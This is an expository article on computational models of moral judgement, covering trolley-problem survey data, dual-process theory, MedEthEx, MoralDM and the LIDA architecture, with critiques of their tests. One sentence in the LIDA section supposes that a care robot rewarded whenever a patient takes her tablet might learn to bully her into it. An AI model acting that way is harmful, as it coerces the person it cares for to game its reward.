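# Computational models of moral judgement that combine utilitarian rules, emotion and learning

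## The three ingredients and the puzzle they were meant to solve

A computational model of moral judgement is a program that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict, such as "permissible" or "try again to persuade the patient". Researchers have built such programs since the mid-2000s, some to make care robots and medical software behave acceptably, others to test a theory of how people judge. One family of these programs combines three ingredients: a rule that adds up good and bad consequences, a number that represents emotion, and a part that learns from examples or works as a network of simple units. Moral Coppélia, which Dutch researchers developed between 2012 and 2014, is the best-known program with all three.

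Much of the argument for combining the three ingredients comes from two imaginary trolley cases with the same death toll. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it and he will die. Most people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man.

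The gap is large. In a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Marc Hauser and colleagues, 89% of participants called the action in the switch case permissible, against 11% for the footbridge. Klein and colleagues (2018) put the same two cases to 6,842 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, and got 71% and 17%. The standardised effect was roughly half the original but still very strong, and it was strong whether or not participants already knew the problem.

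A program whose only input is the number of deaths receives the same input in both cases: one death if the agent acts, five if not. It therefore gives the same answer in both and contradicts the majority in one of them. Adjusting the rule doesn't help. If the programmer requires an action to save at least ten lives for each life it takes, the program rejects pushing the man, but it also rejects the switch. To match the majority in both cases, the program needs some input besides the death toll.

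The opposite majorities do not appear in every sample. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% would turn the trolley and 51% would push the man, so a program that counts deaths would match the majority both times, though only barely for the push. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that about a third were young, college-educated men. The site also asked what the man in the picture should do, which is not quite the same as asking what is permissible. Still, all 42 countries showed more support for the switch than for the push, and a program that only counts deaths cannot produce that difference.

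### Rules, duties and ways of building a program

The death-counting program is a crude utilitarian rule. A full utilitarian program would add up the gains and losses of everyone affected by each available action, then return the action with the highest total. A deontological rule forbids or requires a kind of action whatever its consequences. For example, a deontological program could return "impermissible" for any action that uses a person's death as a means, without adding up gains and losses.

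Many moral rules are less absolute than that. In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross described prima facie duties, which hold unless a more pressing duty overrides them. A program can give each duty a weight for the case at hand and choose the action favoured by the weightiest one. If a patient refuses a tablet, the duty to respect the refusal may outweigh the duty to prevent harm when missing a dose does little harm, but not when missing it is dangerous.

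Psychologists use "utilitarian" and "deontological" more loosely, as names for the answers people give. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) warn that people may give the utilitarian answer without reasoning from utilitarian principles.

A deontological rule against using people as means can explain why people judge the two trolley cases differently, but it does not fit most people's judgements of a variant, the loop case. In the original pair, the man on the bridge would be used to stop the trolley, while the worker on the side track merely happens to be in the way. In the loop case, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley therefore uses that person as a means, just as pushing does, yet 72% of the respondents of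 Awad and colleagues accepted it (again averaged over countries), as did 53% in the replication by Klein and colleagues.

Another candidate is physical force. Bago and colleagues tested it in 45 countries, using two sets of dilemmas and asking participants to rate acceptability from 1 to 9. In the trolley versions, Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries all gave lower ratings to a sacrifice that required the agent's own physical force. The difference was modest, between 0.6 and 1.1 points depending on the group. The main analysis excluded four-fifths of the 27,502 participants, mostly because they already knew such dilemmas or failed attention checks. The effect remained when participants who knew the dilemmas were included.

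*Machine morality* (Wallach, Allen and Smit, 2008) divides the methods of programming moral judgement into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down program starts from principles that its designer states in advance, and a bottom-up program starts from examples, experience or feedback. Yale Scientific, describing Wallach's work, gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people, one of whom refuses her medication. A top-down program for it might contain the line "if skipping the dose is dangerous, try again to persuade the patient". A bottom-up program might start with a hundred past refusals, each labelled with a nurse's verdict, and adjust its weights until its output matches those verdicts. Writing the rules in advance is feasible as long as the designers can foresee the situations, but it becomes harder as the robot gains autonomy. Hybrids of the two methods are common.

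Wallach (2007) counted as "bottom-up" both methods modelled on evolution and child development and fine-tuning, where an engineer adjusts a system until it does what he wants. The term also applies to programs in which simple units produce the answer by their combined activity, even if nobody trained them.

A connectionist network is a program of that last sort. It consists of linked units that pass numbers to one another, and each link has a weight that multiplies the number passing along it. Three units are enough for the trolley pair. The first input unit is 1 if the action saves more lives than it takes, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent must use bodily force on the victim, and 0 otherwise. The third unit adds the weighted inputs, and the program prints "permissible" if the sum is above zero.

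Suppose the weights start at +0.6 and −0.3. The switch case gives 0.6, so the program prints "permissible". The footbridge case gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the program prints "permissible" again, though most people would call this case impermissible. A simple learning procedure corrects the error by subtracting 0.1 from the weight of every active input. After one correction the weights are +0.5 and −0.4, and the footbridge sum is 0.1. After a second they are +0.4 and −0.5, and the sum is −0.1, so the program prints "impermissible". The switch case now gives 0.4, which is still "permissible". A programmer could also have set the final weights by hand.

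### Emotion as the missing input

Emotion entered these models through a proposal from neuroscience. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) argued that the thought of pushing someone to his death causes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this explains why people judge the two cases differently. They tested a general version of the idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

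In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates read 60 dilemmas in the scanner at their own pace and pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train, or which coupon to use. Two coders sorted the moral dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal". A dilemma was personal if the action could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. The footbridge case met all these conditions, as did a case of taking one person's organs to save five others. All other moral dilemmas were impersonal, including both the switch case and a case of keeping the money from a lost wallet.

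Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, all of which earlier imaging studies had linked with emotion. Areas linked with working memory were less active, although one of these differences did not appear in the second experiment. On most measures, impersonal moral dilemmas resembled non-moral dilemmas, such as which coupon to use, more than personal ones, such as whether to push a man off a bridge.

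The reaction times are arguably the more telling result, because activity in an "emotional" area could be a by-product of the judgement rather than a cause of it. If people have an automatic reaction against pushing, those who approve of it must overcome that reaction, which should take time. Greene and colleagues compare this to naming the ink colour of the word "red" when the ink is green. In the personal dilemmas, "appropriate" was significantly slower than "inappropriate", and in the other two kinds there was no such difference. To check whether people are just slow to give unpopular answers, the second experiment included cases where the popular answer went against the presumed emotion, such as smothering a crying baby whose noise would bring enemy soldiers to kill everyone in hiding. Most participants approved, and they were still slow to do so.

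The sample of eighteen students was small, and the researchers called their division into personal and impersonal a "first cut". They described their conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that it concerned how people reach verdicts, not whether those verdicts are right.

The dual-process theory of moral judgement grew out of this work. *Will I Regret It?* (Pletti, Lotto and colleagues, 2016) summarises it as a competition between two systems. One is slow and deliberate, weighs costs and benefits, and favours saving the greater number. The other is fast, automatic and emotional, and raises an alarm against the proposed act. When the act is aversive enough, this emotional response prevails. A second imaging study by Greene's group, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), found that regions associated with abstract reasoning and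 cognitive control are also involved in difficult personal dilemmas, where the utilitarian answer requires a personal violation.

This appealed to people who write programs because it can be reduced to comparing two numbers. If B is the net number of lives saved and E is the strength of the alarm, the program approves the action when B is greater than E. B is 4 in both trolley cases, so setting E to 1 for the switch and 6 for the footbridge reproduces both majorities. But those values of E are invented, and they account for the entire difference between the verdicts. The theory doesn't specify how strong the alarm should be in a new case, so the programmer must choose the number by hand, learn it from data, or calculate it from features such as bodily force.

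The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave reasoning a smaller role. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that moral judgement generally comes from quick, automatic evaluations, which he called intuitions, and that people usually construct their reasoning after they have reached a verdict. He put more weight on social and cultural influence than on private reflection. A program based on Haidt's account would produce the verdict first and generate reasons afterwards, so its justification would be poor evidence of how it reached the verdict. In a dual-process program, the cost-benefit calculation contributes to the verdict and can determine it.

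Both accounts are disputed. Fine questioned Haidt's account in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, and Pletti and colleagues say the evidence linking people's reported feelings to their choices in dilemmas is mixed.

### Two aims and how to test them

A program that outputs "impermissible" for the footbridge case agrees with most of the people in the replication by Klein and colleagues, but no survey can settle whether that answer is morally correct. Builders of moral programs have tried to give the verdict that experts consider correct or to predict the verdict that ordinary people give, often without saying which. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) observed early on, in *Artificial morality*, that different strategies for building such programs call for different criteria of success.

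The medical machine in van Rysewyk's *A hybrid bottom-up and top-down approach to machine medical ethics* is of the expert kind and aims to reproduce the ethical conduct of medical professionals. It combines utilitarian rules and prima facie duties with reasoning from past cases, and was tested on six simulated clinical cases. For such a test to be convincing, the experts should decide their verdicts before seeing the program's output, and someone other than the designer should choose the cases. How often the experts agree with each other also matters. Most philosophers would not push the man off the footbridge, but about a fifth would, so a program whose verdict is to push would fail a test against the majority view but still match some experts.

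A model meant to predict ordinary people's judgements is measured against the answers a specified group gave to a specified question. The choice of group matters a great deal. A model that puts approval of pushing at 17% is exactly right for one of the large samples above and 34 percentage points too low for the other. Percentages are also harder to predict than majorities. A program that prints "permissible" for both the switch and the loop matches the majority in each case, but its output does not capture that people disagree far more about the loop.

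Both kinds of test need a simple baseline for comparison. If nine out of ten cases in a collection have the verdict "impermissible", a program that always prints "impermissible" scores 90%.

The more common weakness is that researchers test a model on the cases they used to build it. The three-unit network above gets both trolley cases right, but this was almost guaranteed, because the training procedure kept changing the weights until it did. A second network could replace the second input with one that is 1 if the victim's death is the means of saving the others and 0 if it is not. The trolley pair produces the same inputs as before, so the same training leads to the same weights and the same perfect score. Only a case left out of the training can distinguish the two networks, and the loop is such a case. It needs no bodily force, so the first network's sum is 0.4 and its verdict is "permissible".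 It does use the victim as a means, so the second network's sum is −0.1 and its verdict is "impermissible". Majorities in both large samples agreed with the first network's verdict.

Statisticians call answers kept aside in this way held-out data. Predicting them correctly is much better evidence for a model than fitting known cases, because the prediction could have been wrong. A designer who sets the weights by hand, already knowing the verdicts, has fitted the model to those cases just as a learning procedure would, and agreement with them shows only that suitable numbers exist. The held-out cases also have to differ in substance from the known ones, because a footbridge case with a tram in place of the trolley would test almost nothing.

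## Trained case classifiers, learned duty rules and MoralDM, 2005 to 2015

In 2005 and 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini built neural networks related to the three-unit trolley network and trained them on cases of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. A case might be that one person kills another in self-defence, or lets someone die for money. *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) describes two of these networks, whose verdicts depended on the motives and consequences of an action. One passed numbers in a single direction, from input to output. The other was recurrent, meaning that some of its activity fed back in as input, so it could take in a case piece by piece.

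Guarini used neural networks to examine particularism, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Such networks seem to support this view because they learn to sort cases without containing any written rule. He concluded that particularists may underestimate the role of certain kinds of principle, and he did not think his networks were sufficient as models of moral reasoning. They could not explain their verdicts, and they processed lists of features rather than arguments. If a person accepts one killing but rejects another that looks just like it, a critic can ask for the relevant difference, and the person may withdraw a verdict if there isn't one. With a network of this kind, the critic can only change a label and retrain it.

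Labels take work to produce. Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics*, proposed taking moral common sense from Japanese web pages instead, as a "safety valve" for household robots. Their program would judge whether something is good or bad by counting how often the words "liked", "loved", "disliked" and "hated" occur near it, with "loved" and "hated" counting 1.3 times as much. If a search for cold beer found 800 "liked", 100 "loved", 90 "disliked" and 10 "hated", the positive total would be 930 and the negative total 103. Their score, Positiveness, is the ratio of these totals. The printed formula divides the negative total by the positive one, which would give popular things low scores, but they describe low scores as bad, so they probably meant the reverse.

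The robot would also look up how usual an action is and what normally follows it. For example, "escaping" is neutral on its own but negative as part of a robbery. Rzepka and Araki suggested that a machine that imitates millions of people might be safer than one that obeys rules written by a few. They found about 41 times as much text on what to do about a cut finger as on what to do when ruling the world, and hoped a robot could use such counts to ignore peculiar options. But the machine's safety would depend on what people write about, and they write a lot about things they would never approve of. Page counts measure only how often people mention something. The paper was a plan for a simulation, and Dehghani could not confirm that anyone had built the system.

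### Learning which medical duty prevails

Anderson, Anderson and Armen built a third early system, which learned from experts. They had first tried a plain utilitarian rule in a program called Jeremy, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). The user enters how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone affected and recommends the action with the highest total. The researchers were dissatisfied with the theory behind Jeremy because it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

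Their next program, MedEthEx, uses prima facie duties. It handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. The three duties are to prevent harm, to improve the patient's life and to respect the patient's autonomy. A user rates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, again from −2 to 2. Only 18 cases are possible, because harm and benefit each have three levels and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not.

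The team trained the program on four of the 18:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The health worker should accept.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours about its safety. The health worker should accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The health worker should try again.
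- A patient who seems depressed refuses simple surgery for a facial growth that has damaged his career and social life. The health worker should try again.

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The negative examples were the same four cases as the positive ones, with the two actions swapped. Anderson and colleagues preferred this to giving each duty a weight because they thought weights could not express how duties interact.

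The learned rules compare the two actions duty by duty. For the cancer patient, trying again is 2 points better on both harm and benefit but 2 points worse on autonomy. One learned clause ranks an action above the other if it is at least 1 point better on harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy, so the output is "try again". For the patient with religious beliefs, trying again is 4 points better on both harm and benefit but 3 points worse on autonomy, so that clause doesn't apply. A different clause ranks an action above the other if it is at least 3 points better on autonomy, and the output is "accept". Under all the clauses together, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would either cause some harm or forfeit a large benefit.

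The program learned a rule from four examples, and the rule also covers the other 14 cases. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the team chose the examples, which happened to include exactly one case for each of the rule's four clauses. The correct verdicts came from a book by two bioethicists and from the team's own ethicist. The user has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which may be the hardest part of the judgement in a real clinic.

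### Protected values

MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University in the United States, was meant to agree with ordinary people, including when they reject the utilitarian answer, whereas MedEthEx was meant to agree with ethicists. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) based MoralDM on the psychology of protected values, or sacred values, which are things people refuse to trade for anything else, such as human life or, for some, a forest or a piece of land.

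Protected values seem to attach to actions more than to outcomes. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) report three experiments in which these values were associated with omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting. A later review, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, offers a reason why the bias favours inaction. Doing nothing always satisfies a rule against causing deaths, whereas a rule against ever letting someone die could create endless obligations to act.

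MoralDM's standard example is a scenario from Ritov and Baron. During a famine, you learn that a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp when a second camp holds more people. If you redirect the convoy, you will save 1,000 people in the second camp, but 100 people in the first will die. Redirecting the convoy is the right choice under a utilitarian rule, but participants tended not to do it.

### The convoy case in MoralDM

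Because MoralDM cannot process the scenario as the psychologists wrote it, an experimenter first rewrites it in short, simple sentences, such as "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp." A language program called EA NLU then turns these sentences into logical statements, using a database of 1.2 million facts about everyday objects and events. If a sentence is ambiguous, for instance in its use of the word "in", the experimenter picks the right meaning from a menu. The resulting statements describe a choice between an order and inaction. In this representation, inaction leads to the deaths of a set of 1,000 people, and the order saves them but leads to the deaths of a set of 100.

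This procedure is meant to reduce what Dehghani and colleagues call tailorability, the freedom to describe each case in whatever way makes the model succeed. A modeller who writes the logical statements by hand can include exactly the facts that the model needs. Because several other projects used EA NLU, its conventions were not designed around MoralDM's answers. The experimenters still do the rewriting and choose the readings.

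The database lists protected values for the culture that the researchers want to model, including the death of a person. The program checks the consequences of each option against this list. It finds a match in the convoy case because people die.

MoralDM adds up the outcomes of each option, counting +1 for a life saved and −1 for a death. Redirecting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, which scores 900. Doing nothing scores −900. If no protected value were involved, MoralDM would now choose the option with the higher score, as a utilitarian rule does.

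When a protected value is involved, the program first checks whether the two options differ enough to matter. It uses order-of-magnitude reasoning, an engineering method for comparing quantities roughly. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues compare it to a coarse balance in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*. Such a balance registers a difference in weight only if the difference is large enough. A number k between 0 and 1 sets the coarseness. Two quantities are "close" if their difference is at most k times the larger one, and "distant" otherwise.

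For the two death tolls, 100 and 1,000, the program sets k to 1 minus their ratio, which is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. It treats the quantities as "close" if their difference is less than k times the larger one, and as "distant" if it is more. The difference is 900, and 0.9 times 1,000 is also 900, so k starts exactly on the border. The program then adjusts k by a small number, ε, which is (1 − k)/k when k is at least one half, here about 0.11. If there is a protected value, the program adds ε, which raises k to its maximum of 1. The difference of 900 is less than 1,000, so the quantities are close. If there is no protected value, the program subtracts ε, which lowers k to about 0.79. The difference is now more than 790, so the quantities are distant.

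The published calculation for the convoy instead uses scores of 900 and −900, and its arithmetic is wrong. Ignoring the sign, their ratio is 1, so k is 0. When k is below one half, ε is k/(1 − k), which is also 0 here, but Dehghani and colleagues state that ε is 1. Even if k does rise to 1, the scores differ by 1,800, twice the larger magnitude, so they should count as distant. The paper reports them as close. A second published example, about road safety, has the same problem. Presumably the code did something that the formulas do not describe.

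In the version that works, adding even a tiny ε always makes the quantities close, because k always starts on the border. One death against a million lives saved gives the same result as 100 against 1,000. Dehghani and colleagues write that people become less sensitive to numbers when a protected value is at stake, and describe a mode in which a large enough difference overrides the value. Under their formulas, though, k works as an on/off switch, and the size of the difference has no effect.

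A separate adjustment to k can counteract this. It depends on whether the action redirects the threat or moves the victim, which is one way to distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case. In Dehghani's dissertation, redirecting the threat lowers k and moving the victim raises it, but the 2008 papers contradict each other about the direction. The adjustment does not apply in the convoy case, where the program finds no causal difference between the options.

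When there is a protected value and the options are close, MoralDM is supposed to choose the option that does not violate the value. In the convoy case, people die either way, so by the program's own test both options involve the value. The last condition of the rule printed in the dissertation decides between them by requiring the chosen option to be an inaction. MoralDM leaves the convoy on its way to the first camp because its designers wrote omission bias into the rule.

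While the rules run, an analogy module looks for similar cases that the program has already solved. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, which matches two descriptions by their relations more than by their surface details. In the solved road-safety case, a programme saves 50 lives a year in one area, and the same money could save 200 in another, but the 50 would then die. Both this case and the convoy case involve a choice between doing nothing and moving help from a smaller group to a larger one, though they have little else in common. The engine therefore carries the road-safety answer, "do nothing", over to the convoy.

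The program uses the analogy only if the two cases are similar enough and their options have the same order-of-magnitude relation. If several solved cases qualify, it chooses the option with the most support. In the 2008 version, the program follows the rules when the two modules disagree, and if one module has no answer, it uses the other's. In the convoy case, both modules return "do nothing".

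### Tests against human majorities

The scenarios used to test MoralDM came from Ritov and Baron's study and a 2007 study by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich. An answer counted as correct if it matched that of the majority of participants. Dehghani and colleagues tested two sets of scenarios. In *MoralDM*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues ran the program on every scenario from both studies.

| Scenarios | Full program correct | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
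|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from the two studies | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| All four from Waldmann and Dieterich | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All twelve from Ritov and Baron | 11 | 8 | 11 |

The sets overlap, so the evidence consists of 16 scenarios in total, and the program got 15 right. EA NLU could not translate eight of Ritov and Baron's twelve scenarios, so the researchers wrote the logical statements for those by hand. This brings back the tailorability they wanted to avoid.

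Each module made up for some of the other's failures. In a scenario about Israeli settlements, the rules returned no answer because the database did not list land as a protected value for Israelis. The analogy module still found the majority's answer by comparing the scenario with similar ones, such as one about a nature reserve.

But it is very hard to do badly on these scenarios. The researchers chose cases in which utilitarian predictions fail because participants prefer the option with the smaller total benefit, so a program that always picks the smaller total would get every case right. None of the tests checks whether MoralDM gives the utilitarian answer when most people do. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, a later paper from the same group, Blass and Forbus (2015) used eight scenarios by Waldmann and Dieterich. They left out the rest of their collection because the right answer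 in all the others was "do nothing". If the others include Ritov and Baron's twelve, as seems likely, a program that always prints "do nothing" scores 12 out of 12 on that set and beats MoralDM. This would also explain how the analogy module could do so well on it, because when every solved case has the same answer, the module can return only that answer or none.

Dehghani also fitted the analogy module's threshold for how similar two cases must be, trying several values on four scenarios from the test set and keeping the best, 0.45.

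A third experiment measured how the analogy module improves with experience. Dehghani and colleagues took the eight scenarios from the first test and formed every possible library of one to seven solved cases, 254 in all. They then ran the module, without the rules, on the scenarios missing from each library. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the size of the library and reached 75% (six of eight scenarios) with seven cases. The module also answered more often as the library grew, and its share of wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, a change that was not statistically significant.

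The original rules failed the most informative test. Dehghani gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran who were attending university or preparing for it. As expected, most of those who held the relevant protected value chose inaction in two of the dilemmas, 89% in a case about a forest and 85% in a case about financial aid to a factory. But in the convoy case, 67% of participants regarded human life as a protected value, and 79% of these people redirected the convoy. In a similar case about species of fish, 81% of those with a protected value chose to act.

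Many participants explained that it is right to sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one. Dehghani took this as evidence of a distinct way of reasoning, in which people hold a value sacred and give up part of it to protect the rest. He added a rule that makes the program choose the option that saves more if the culture approves of sacrifice. MoralDM then matched the Iranian majorities in all four cases, but since he wrote the rule after seeing the answers, the match is no evidence that the rule is right. In the convoy case, the new rule gives the same verdict as a plain utilitarian rule. Only the participants' explanations distinguish the two, and MoralDM was tested on choices, not explanations.

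### Retrieval and generalisation

The original analogy module compared each new case with every solved case in its memory. This is feasible with seven cases but not with the number of experiences a person has. Blass and Forbus replaced the exhaustive search with a model of human memory called MAC/FAC. It first makes a quick, crude comparison of the cases' contents and keeps at most three candidates, then applies the slower structural comparison to those.

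Surface details easily mislead the quick stage. In one of Waldmann and Dieterich's scenarios, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests, and someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one. In another, someone could throw a guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted throwing the bomb and rejected throwing the guest. The two scenarios are each other's closest surface match, so a program that has stored one will tend to retrieve the wrong precedent when given the other.

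Blass and Forbus hoped to solve this by merging cases into generalisations. A program called SAGE combines similar cases and records how many of them share each fact. If a bomb case and a trolley case are merged, the bomb appears in only half of the cases, while the relation between the act and the death appears in all of them. Facts below a certain frequency drop out of later comparisons, which leaves something like a rule without anyone having written one.

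The experiment used eight scenarios in four pairs like the bomb pair. Each pair contained one act that people accept and one that they reject, so a program that always prints "do nothing" would get only half of them right. The experiment is therefore a much better test than the earlier ones. For each scenario, three of the other seven had the same verdict and four had the opposite one. The researchers built libraries from every possible selection of those seven and compared retrieval from generalisations only, from individual cases only, and from both. The baseline was an exhaustive search of all solved cases.

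With libraries of up to four cases, the three conditions did about equally well. With five to seven, generalisations alone beat the other two, and over the whole experiment generalisations alone did exactly as well as the exhaustive search. With all seven cases available, generalisations alone and the mixture both reached 100%, while individual cases fell to 75%, from close to 100% with libraries of four. Blass and Forbus explain in a supplement that the program retrieves at most three cases at a time and can retry only once, so the misleading precedents in a large library can keep it from retrieving the useful ones.

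These scores need careful interpretation, because the program could not give a wrong answer. It rejects any analogy that contradicts the facts it already has about the new case, so "accuracy" means the share of scenarios for which it found any answer. It could find one only if the library contained at least one case with the same verdict, and a single such case was nearly always enough. A library of one case has a suitable match three times in seven, and a library of four almost always has one, which accounts for most of the improvement with experience.

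The program also had a good deal of help. People's verdicts on the eight scenarios fit the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids it as a means. Blass and Forbus write that their program followed this principle without being given it explicitly, but hand-written rules labelled the harm in each scenario as a means or a side effect, and each solved case came with a justification that included this label. The program still had to find the right precedent among misleading ones, which is a real result about memory, but it did not have to discover which feature matters.

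Blass and Forbus report a clear improvement on the original MoralDM, which never got above 75%, and say the eight scenarios were the same. But according to the earlier paper, its eight scenarios came from both psychology studies, so the two figures may not be comparable.

### The missing emotion

Dehghani and colleagues cite the anger people often feel when someone challenges their protected values as one reason to treat such values differently from ordinary ones. MoralDM does not represent this anger. The program looks up a stored fact about the culture, and if the fact applies, the calculation changes. The number k alters the verdict, but it is not an emotional variable, because a person's feelings do not affect it. The program does not distinguish an angry participant from a calm one with the same protected value.

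In the dual-process theory, the emotional alarm varies in strength, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it, and a frightened or distracted person might judge differently from a relaxed one. MoralDM's formulas cannot predict either effect. They also give only one verdict per culture, although a third of the Iranian participants did not regard life as a protected value, and a fifth of those who did regard it as one still refused to redirect the convoy.

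The 2015 extension did not add emotion either. Blass and Forbus cite Haidt and propose analogy as the fast process behind moral judgement. But the quick evaluations Haidt describes are feelings that something is good or bad, whereas the program matches one logical description to another.

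## The LIDA design for a complete moral agent, 2008 to 2011

MedEthEx and MoralDM each handled one kind of problem, and neither could have controlled a robot that lives with people. Wallach, Allen and Smit had such robots in mind in *Machine morality* (2008), where they argued that stated principles and learning each have limits, and that designers might have to combine the two.

Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to explain why principles are difficult to apply. The laws require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Asimov based many plots on what the laws leave open, such as conflicting orders from two people. To apply them, a robot would also have to know their exceptions and understand human motives. A utilitarian rule presents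 the same difficulty. To add up the consequences of a skipped tablet, a care robot would first have to predict the patient's health and mood, and work out when it had enough information to stop.

Learning saves designers from having to write everything down, but it is slow, even on a computer that can simulate many generations of agents in a few seconds. It also needs a goal, and Wallach thought it unclear what goal would make an evolving program moral. A robot rewarded whenever the patient takes her tablet might learn to bully her into taking it. In a hybrid, learning would supply flexible responses and principles would check them.

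A machine that deals with people would need more than this, including emotion and a theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what others believe and intend. For example, if a patient refuses a drug because she believes a false rumour, the robot should correct the rumour, and it can do so only if it represents her belief separately from the facts.

The case for emotion is less straightforward. People use feelings to cut short calculations that would otherwise never end, and they often work out what is acceptable as they go along, by reacting to each other. Yet Wallach granted that a computer without emotions, desires or prejudices might seem to be the perfect moral reasoner. He thought a financial program could calculate net welfare without any emotional skill, but a robot in a hospital or a home would have to read people's emotions. He left open whether such a robot would need emotions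 of its own.

### The global workspace

In 2010, Wallach, Franklin and Allen described in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* how one agent could have all these abilities. They called the moral programs of the time, including MedEthEx, "rudimentary". They started from LIDA, a general model of human cognition from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, rather than designing another program just for moral cases. They argued that LIDA's ordinary decision mechanisms could also make many moral decisions. LIDA grew out of IDA, a working program that found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty.

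LIDA is based on global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and groups of them compete for attention. The winning group's information enters a "global workspace" and is broadcast to all the other processes, which can then contribute to a response. Baars identifies this broadcast information with the contents of consciousness. While someone drives, for example, information about the road often wins, but once she has checked the road, information from the radio can win for a while.

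In LIDA, this competition is part of a repeating cycle. Franklin's group estimates that people go through five to ten cycles a second. Each lasts about 300 milliseconds and overlaps with the next. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from neuroscience, though suggestive, is not conclusive.

### One cycle

Their main moral example concerns software piracy. An employee uses Photoshop, an expensive image-editing program, under her company's licence. She has got used to it and feels the urge to copy it onto her home computer.

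For a LIDA agent in her position, the cycle would begin with perception. LIDA's perceptual memory is a network of linked nodes that stand for such things as objects, categories, actions and feelings. What the agent senses activates some nodes, and these pass activation on to others. All nodes whose activation exceeds a threshold enter a temporary store called the workspace. In this case they might include nodes for Photoshop, the home computer and the pleasure of using Photoshop at home.

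At this stage, feelings attach to what the agent perceives. Each feeling has its own node, which is either always positive or always negative, and the node's activation at a given moment is the feeling's strength. The contents of the workspace then call up memories, which may bring further feelings, such as embarrassment about an earlier reprimand. Small special-purpose programs called codelets assemble all this into a model of the current situation.

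The model usually contains more than LIDA can deal with at once. Other codelets, called attention codelets, each search it for a particular kind of content and enter what they find into the competition. Feelings add activation to the entries they belong to, so an emotionally charged idea is more likely to win. LIDA broadcasts the winner to the whole system. The main recipient is procedural memory, which stores templates for actions. Each template consists of a context, an action and an expected result. If the context matches the broadcast, the action becomes a candidate, and any feelings in that context raise or lower its chances of being selected. LIDA then selects one action and carries it out.

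Emotion therefore affects both what the agent attends to and what it does. The simplest dual-process program uses emotion only once, when it compares the strength of an alarm with the number of lives saved, so it always takes the number of lives into account. In LIDA, by contrast, a strong aversion to pushing a man off a bridge could keep information about the five people on the track out of the broadcast.

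### Deliberation about a rule

Most decisions, including most moral ones, take a single cycle. A new situation tends to need more, because no stored action fits it well. Wallach and colleagues based this slower process on William James's 1890 account of the will, in which some ideas propose an action and others object to it or support it. In LIDA, attention codelets fill all three roles, and another codelet keeps time.

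In the Photoshop case, a proposer wins the competition, and the idea of copying the program is broadcast. This activates a template for deliberation, whose first step is to start a timer and write the proposal into the workspace. Because the agent already associates copying with stealing, the proposal retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory. An objector codelet turns the rule into the objection that copying Photoshop would be stealing. When the objection wins a later cycle, the timer stops and resets.

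A supporter may then point out that the employee would use the program for work, which benefits the company that paid for it, and the timer starts again. The next objection is that she would also use it for her own projects. If the timer runs out before a new objection, the proposal goes to action selection with so much activation that only an emergency is likely to stop it.

To keep this from going on forever, LIDA reduces a codelet's activation each time the codelet wins and shortens the timer slightly at each restart. An approaching deadline shortens the timer further, so the agent may act before it has dealt with every objection.

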